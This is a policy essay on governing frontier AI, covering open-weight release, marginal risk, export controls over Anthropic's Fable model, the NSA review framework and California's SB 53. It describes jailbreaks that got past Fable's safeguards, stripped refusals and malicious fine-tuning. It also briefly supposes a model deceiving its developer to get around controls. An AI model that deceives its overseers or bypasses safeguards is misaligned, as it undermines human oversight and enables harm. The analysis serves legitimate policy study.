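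David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident shows that open weights can be very useful to a defender, but one case can't show whether they help defenders more than attackers overall. Programmes for verified users could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined one in advance, though waiting two days for approval would be impractical during an attack. Verification also would not have kept the credentials in-house.

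### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

Amodei disagreed about safety because he saw no reason to assume that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might heavily favour attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chips for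 China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of another model's answers.

Anthropic competes with cheap open models, so it has commercial reasons to be cautious about them. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. The report makes Amodei's statement less reassuring, though such lobbying would not contradict it, since a restriction can fall well short of a ban.

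Some evidence from software supports Amodei's doubts. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before every user has the update, so an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. In a 29 October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, a newer version of Z.ai's model, fixes that had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders can use the same skill to check a patch, but they still have to deliver the update to everyone.

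Open-weight models also tend to refuse fewer requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the argument that open weights help defenders is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

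All of this is more serious because publishing weights is irreversible. A developer that only hosts a model can still decide to publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. If people later find a better way to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, that method will work on every published copy, including those on criminals' computers.

AI Frontiers answers that this reasoning could justify withholding every frontier model indefinitely, leaving everyone to rent access from a few companies. It favours publishing weights by default and restricting them only when strong evidence shows a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. For example, banks can block payments to criminals, and companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. It would still accept a rule requiring outside tests before release and a written justification for publishing.

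Amodei and AI Frontiers therefore both accept testing before release, but they differ on what should happen when the results are unclear, as they often are. Publication by default seems right for most models, because the benefits are large and the possible harm is limited, but it is hard to defend for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That premise is now out of date, given the cyber abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI have since found in their own models.

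### Marginal risk

Supporters of publication often reply that the danger already exists. Marginal risk is the way to check this claim:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

The second term has to include everything an attacker could use instead. For Model M and biological weapons, that includes textbooks, the internet and other open models with their refusals removed.

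Suppose testers give novices a set of laboratory planning steps. Novices complete 20% of the steps with only the internet, 30% with the best open model already available, and 60% with M, an unreleased model. Publishing M would add 30 percentage points to what a determined novice could already do. If another developer had already published a model that got novices to 58%, M would add only 2 points, and withholding it would achieve very little even though it is just as capable.

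A hosted model with the same ability as M should count for less in this comparison, because its developer can filter requests and ban accounts. It should still count, because jailbreaks can get past such filters. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for models from xAI and Google.

If a rival is going to publish a model like M in four months, publishing M now brings the danger forward by four months. That could matter a great deal if vaccine makers or DNA suppliers would use the time to prepare. A rival's plans are also an easy excuse, since each developer can point to the other's and both can publish sooner than either would have alone.

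Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten successive open models each raise the novices' score by 3 points, the score goes from 30% to 60%, yet a developer that judges only marginal risk could approve all ten. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. A sensible developer would use both measures, marginal risk to judge what one release would change and a fixed baseline to track how far the total danger has grown.

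### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

OpenAI applied both measures before it released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. Testing whether the models refused harmful requests would have been of little use, because anyone could remove the refusals. The company therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as possible.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating threats, let the model browse the web, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered versions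 with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level in OpenAI's framework. The altered versions performed worse than o3, which was below High, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they did not reach that level. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to open models' biological ability, and said the results contributed to the decision to publish.

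This experiment is a much better test than asking the model to misbehave and recording its refusals. OpenAI also used stronger training methods than most attackers could. But the company chose the tasks, ran the tests and made the release decision itself, and future techniques may get more capability out of the same weights. The experiment also provides little evidence about publishing the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, o3 about 147 and GPT-5 about 150.

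A developer might instead prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, the researchers first removed material on biological threats from the training text. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, which a second model then judged.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

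However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also small, and a frontier model might work out more of what it had not read. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it.

M's developer can estimate the danger by repeating OpenAI's test on the finished model. Filtering M's training data at that point would require repeating the nine-week training run, so the developer needed to choose filtering before it knew how capable M would be.

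### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models largely determines marginal risk. Defenders can also use it to estimate how long they have before a new ability becomes available without safeguards.

The newest overall estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dates from 3 December 2026. It measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

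Estimates of the lag in cyber ability are larger. AISI's July evaluation covered two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry later made a similar comparison with GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Published | Source | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 4 months |
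| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall | About 3 months |

Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can hide a large difference in what they can do. CAISI and AISI asked Kimi K3 to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

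Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are, since developers can train towards tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Three months is therefore a fair estimate of how long ordinary users wait for an open equivalent, but it is probably too short for the most dangerous skills.

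Chinese developers may now fall further behind. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts their use of advanced chips in some overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next large model is behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could increase the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the gap could be nine months if developers also get better at blocking distillation. American open models would limit the effect, though, since Ergo is only about six months behind.

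### The American argument over Chinese models

Kimi K3 performed well enough to alarm American officials. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

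Discussion then moved to narrower measures. On 1 October, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten named Chinese companies. According to Zhou, it would also cover "derivative models", including other developers' models built substantially from the banned companies' weights or outputs.

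On 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies widely use Chinese open models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open model competes on both price and performance. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen recommended removing Chinese models from government systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration has also considered making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models.

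By early December 2026, the United States had not banned businesses from using Chinese open models or punished the companies that make them. An earlier order kept DeepSeek's models out of civilian federal agencies, and the November chip rule limits the computing power available to train new ones. The proposals on government use were not yet law. On 3 December, congressional leaders were still finishing the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

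A government agency may reasonably refuse a model if it cannot rule out hidden behaviour, as it might refuse a foreign supplier's network equipment, but a ban on private use would do little to prevent attacks. As Amodei himself argues, criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so they would keep using the weights while law-abiding companies paid more for something else.

### The EU's partial exemption

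The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some requirements. They do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators or the information package for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a European representative. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use.

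Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not count as "free and open-source" if its licence allows only research or requires large companies to obtain separate permission, or if the provider charges for it. Providers of models that do qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption ends if the model carries systemic risk, and the provider then has the same duties as a closed developer. This limit is sensible because regulators can learn a lot about a model's design from its published weights, but publishing them does nothing to reduce the harm the model could cause.

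The limit is less strict than it looks because the Act relies on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. All three are below the 10^25 threshold, although the two Chinese models were among the strongest open models of their time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would need to do so before the weights were released to prevent much harm.

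### If M's developer published the weights

Model M, at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold, so an open licence would not exempt it. Its developer would have to assess M without the filters that protect a hosted version, because people could use it that way after publication. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would still decide whether to publish.

That decision would be the last to cover every copy of M. Each holder could then change the rules for their own copy, so a hospital could keep the safeguards that a criminal removed.

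Users would gain a great deal of control over their own work but none over what other holders of the weights did. People who never use AI but could be harmed by it would have no say.

If no comparable weights were public, M's developer should keep the model on its own servers. It could offer biology researchers verified access and publish a smaller model trained on filtered data, which would give most users much of the independence they want. If a rival published a model as helpful as M, withholding M would prevent much less harm, so the decision about M would depend on the least cautious company able to build something similar.

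## The case for national security agencies: government review and orders

A developer can test whether its model finds flaws in software, but it is much less likely to learn that a foreign intelligence service is buying access to the model through a front company, or that a missile system has the same flaws. An intelligence agency may know both but be unable to tell the developer, because the warning could expose a source or show an enemy where to attack. In such cases, only people with access to this information can judge how dangerous the model is.

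An early look at new models also gives a government time to prepare. Semafor's *View*, a column on the American review scheme, argues that this head start could be valuable for both attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep it private, though the columnist concedes that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that it could first make sure the country's security agencies were well enough protected.

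The other argument is that agencies can act faster than Congress can pass a law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in 2023 and expected it to set basic rules for advanced AI, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he was still waiting in 2026. If a government learns that criminals can get attack tools from a public model, it can't wait for a new law. Some critics of the American system accept part of the case for agency review. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other technologies with civilian and military uses for decades.

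### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, which set up America's voluntary review on 2 June 2026, deals first with cyber defence. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies could voluntarily coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

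The part on new models gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber ability. The NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose those partners together.

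The 30-day period therefore comes before the first outside release, which may be well before the public launch. If a company planned to give a few banks access on 31 October, the government could start testing on 1 October. Under the same arrangement, officials would have seen Mythos before the Glasswing partners did and helped to choose those partners.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without an existing or new statute. However, the disclaimer covers only the review scheme. A later section preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

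The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order puts an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers may not know in advance whether a model is over the threshold, and the public cannot comment on where the threshold is set. The firm also expects a voluntary scheme to become harder to refuse once most leading companies have joined.

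The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If it were published, adversaries would learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and developers could train a model to score just below the limit. But the government could still publish the rule for when a model needs review. De Mooy notes that export regulations have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A public threshold for cyber ability would be rougher, because no measure of it is as simple as key length, but companies could still use it to decide when to ask for a review.

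### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the review framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. The order requires secrecy for the test but not for the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

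Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on a meeting with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

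Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more useful but leaves less time to fix any problems reviewers find.

The framework excludes open models and, according to Axios, expressly avoids restricting them once they are public. The more serious gap is the lack of review before publication, when it could still make a difference. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

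Only a few companies attended the briefing. Fortune (2026) found that smaller and open-source developers feared the scheme would entrench closed models with government approval. The White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so they relied largely on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

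The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether a developer in the scheme could share its model with other governments. The answer matters to Britain's AISI, which helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

OpenAI put its Astra model through the review before releasing it in September. According to NDTV Profit, Altman called the process productive and said of taking part, "But we of course did it". Outsiders know little about how officials conducted the review, and they may also learn less from the government's civilian testers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carry out the executive order.

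### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

What happened to Anthropic in June helps explain Altman's "of course". The company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had also worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable's safeguards.

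On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It raised the report with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large banks planned to use it (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* describes the call). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

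Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m., Fable's users had lost access.

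Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, while Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to Mythos. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

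Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

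In its own, more detailed list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Ten days before the shutdown, the executive order had described this kind of early access as voluntary, but Anthropic had now promised it to a department that could switch its models off again.

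### How export controls reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, usually through published rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

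The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An employer would therefore need a licence to share the technology with a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not with a Canadian who has permanent residence.

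The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies had also built the models into their own software, so a foreign employee's request could reach Fable through an American employer's account. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to identify the person behind every request, starting that evening.

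Lawyers disagree about whether using a model remotely counts as an export. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control, provided the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

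Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the code. Commerce might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But in a similar case, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export under the regulations, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

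Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal position more plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that an answer helping someone build a cyberattack tool might count as technology. To justify cutting off every foreign user on that theory, Commerce would need to show that Fable's filters were too weak to stop such answers. The letter, however, placed controls on the models as a whole and identified no such answers. Export law most clearly covers the weights, but they never left Anthropic's servers.

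Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

### Reasons, objections and motives

Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter gave fear of foreign military intelligence as the reason for the controls. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through Fable's safeguards, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. White House officials also described the controls as a last resort, according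 to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had received no written details and that the reported bypass was minor. It later tested weaker models on the same tasks, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. In one case, the Amazon researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore stop almost every new release. It does support a government power to block unsafe models under a clear statute.

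Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this demonstration added almost nothing to what attackers already had, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to Mythos's more dangerous abilities. Officials who had just heard from several companies might reasonably have wanted a few days' pause to find out. That would have been easier to justify than an order that also locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The exemption for those employees came two weeks later.

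The government has not published evidence of a greater danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. He also confirmed that BIS had not sent the letter to other departments for review, as it does with licence applications, and said the law did not require it to. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that Congress set for emerging technologies and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

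Some critics suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June directive as proof that the department had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

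The record fits either account. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, as Sacks had said it would. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber skills. An official told Axios that those models had not reached Mythos's level, but outsiders cannot check this without published criteria.

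The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that another administration might have done the same, and that the action may have been legitimate. The think tank is more worried that secret discretion could be abused. Before an election, for example, a president could declare one party's national committee a trusted partner and deny the other party early access to a powerful model.

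### When a voluntary review is hard to refuse

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. The company had planned an open launch but limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

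Asked whether BIS could make the next developer come forward, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. A developer may still legally decline a review, but it has to take that warning into account. "De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of the system for the few companies at the frontier. However, an ordinary licensing system would also give them published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, while the executive order expressly creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

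The government has few options between persuasion and a shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it needs remedies proportionate to the danger and a standard way to evaluate models. In June, for instance, officials might have required Anthropic to send all of Fable's security questions to a weaker model until the company repaired the filters. Export law is poorly suited to such an order because it mainly controls who may receive a technology.

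Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. Governments could use such a scale to choose between a warning, a repair and a recall, although the companies drafting it also sell or host the models.

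### Model M and the two powers

Model M could help someone make a biological weapon, but its cyber skills are ordinary. Under the text of the executive order, the NSA's director would therefore have no reason, based on the agency's test, to call M a covered frontier model. The August framework might be wider, since it reportedly refers to "national security risks" without clearly defining them, and a biological weapon is clearly such a risk. M's developer could ask officials what the phrase means, but couldn't look up a definition.

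Just Security explains that BIS can also issue an order through an "is informed" letter about activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Given the developer's own test results, such activities would be a more natural basis for an order against M than military intelligence was for the order against Fable. Commerce would still have to defend treating the use of a hosted model as an export.

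| Question | Voluntary review | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The NSA's director, using a secret test of cyber ability | The Commerce Department, case by case |
| Who measures M against it? | Government testers, if the developer gives them access | The Commerce Department, which need not publish its evidence |
| Who decides what follows? | The developer, under whatever pressure officials apply | The Commerce Department |
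| Who can reverse that decision? | The developer, while it holds the weights | The Commerce Department, or a court if a challenge succeeds |
| Who can change the rule? | The president | The Commerce Department for its regulations; Congress for the law behind them |

If M's developer could not check its users' nationality, it would probably have to shut M down for everyone, as Anthropic did. Much of the order's protection would come from this side effect, because an American biology graduate planning an attack is as dangerous as a foreign one, but an order about foreign nationals would not legally apply to the American.

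The order would also have to arrive before the developer published the weights, because export regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

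## The case for shared control: disclosure laws, outside auditors and a power to block

When the Commerce Department cut off Fable in June 2026, it set the limit, decided that Anthropic had crossed it, chose the remedy and later chose when to lift it. Anthropic has much the same control under its own scaling policy, since it writes the rules and judges whether it has broken them. In both cases, outsiders have little chance to correct a mistake.

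Supporters of shared control would divide this work, as most countries do with company accounts. Managers prepare the accounts to standards set by others, an outside auditor checks the figures, and a regulator can take the company to court. For frontier models, a legislature could set the duties, outside experts could test the models, and developers could keep making everyday release decisions. A public agency could intervene if the tests went badly, and the developer could appeal to a court.

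Somebody else could then stop a careless or self-interested decision. But shared control is slower, and each party may assume that another is doing the checking. No country has built the whole system, although three American states have passed laws with parts of it.

### California's law on company frameworks

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into frontier models, test the models before and after launch, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill amid fears that it would hurt the state's AI industry. He then convened experts to recommend a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*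 (2025).

The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

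A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

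In the framework, the company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights, and must cover its internal use of its models, among other topics. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

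Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Based on public information, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face probably would not have qualified, because nobody reported injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. It could have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

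Most importantly, SB 53 turns a company's own promise into a legal duty. If a large developer breaks its framework or misleads the public about following it, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on these risks can report breaches to the attorney general. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

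Under SB 53, a company can still change its promise. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. A company could therefore drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The penalty may also encourage vague promises. A company that commits to testing every model monthly can be sued if it misses a month, so a cautious lawyer would recommend promising to test "as appropriate", which is much harder to enforce.

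Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the case for starting with disclosure anyway: it builds evidence for future rules without freezing a technology that is still changing. Disclosure was a sensible place to start in 2025, when legislators knew little about how companies made these decisions. It is less convincing as a permanent arrangement, because publishing a weak framework does not strengthen it.

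### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version copies much of SB 53, including the compute and revenue tests (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

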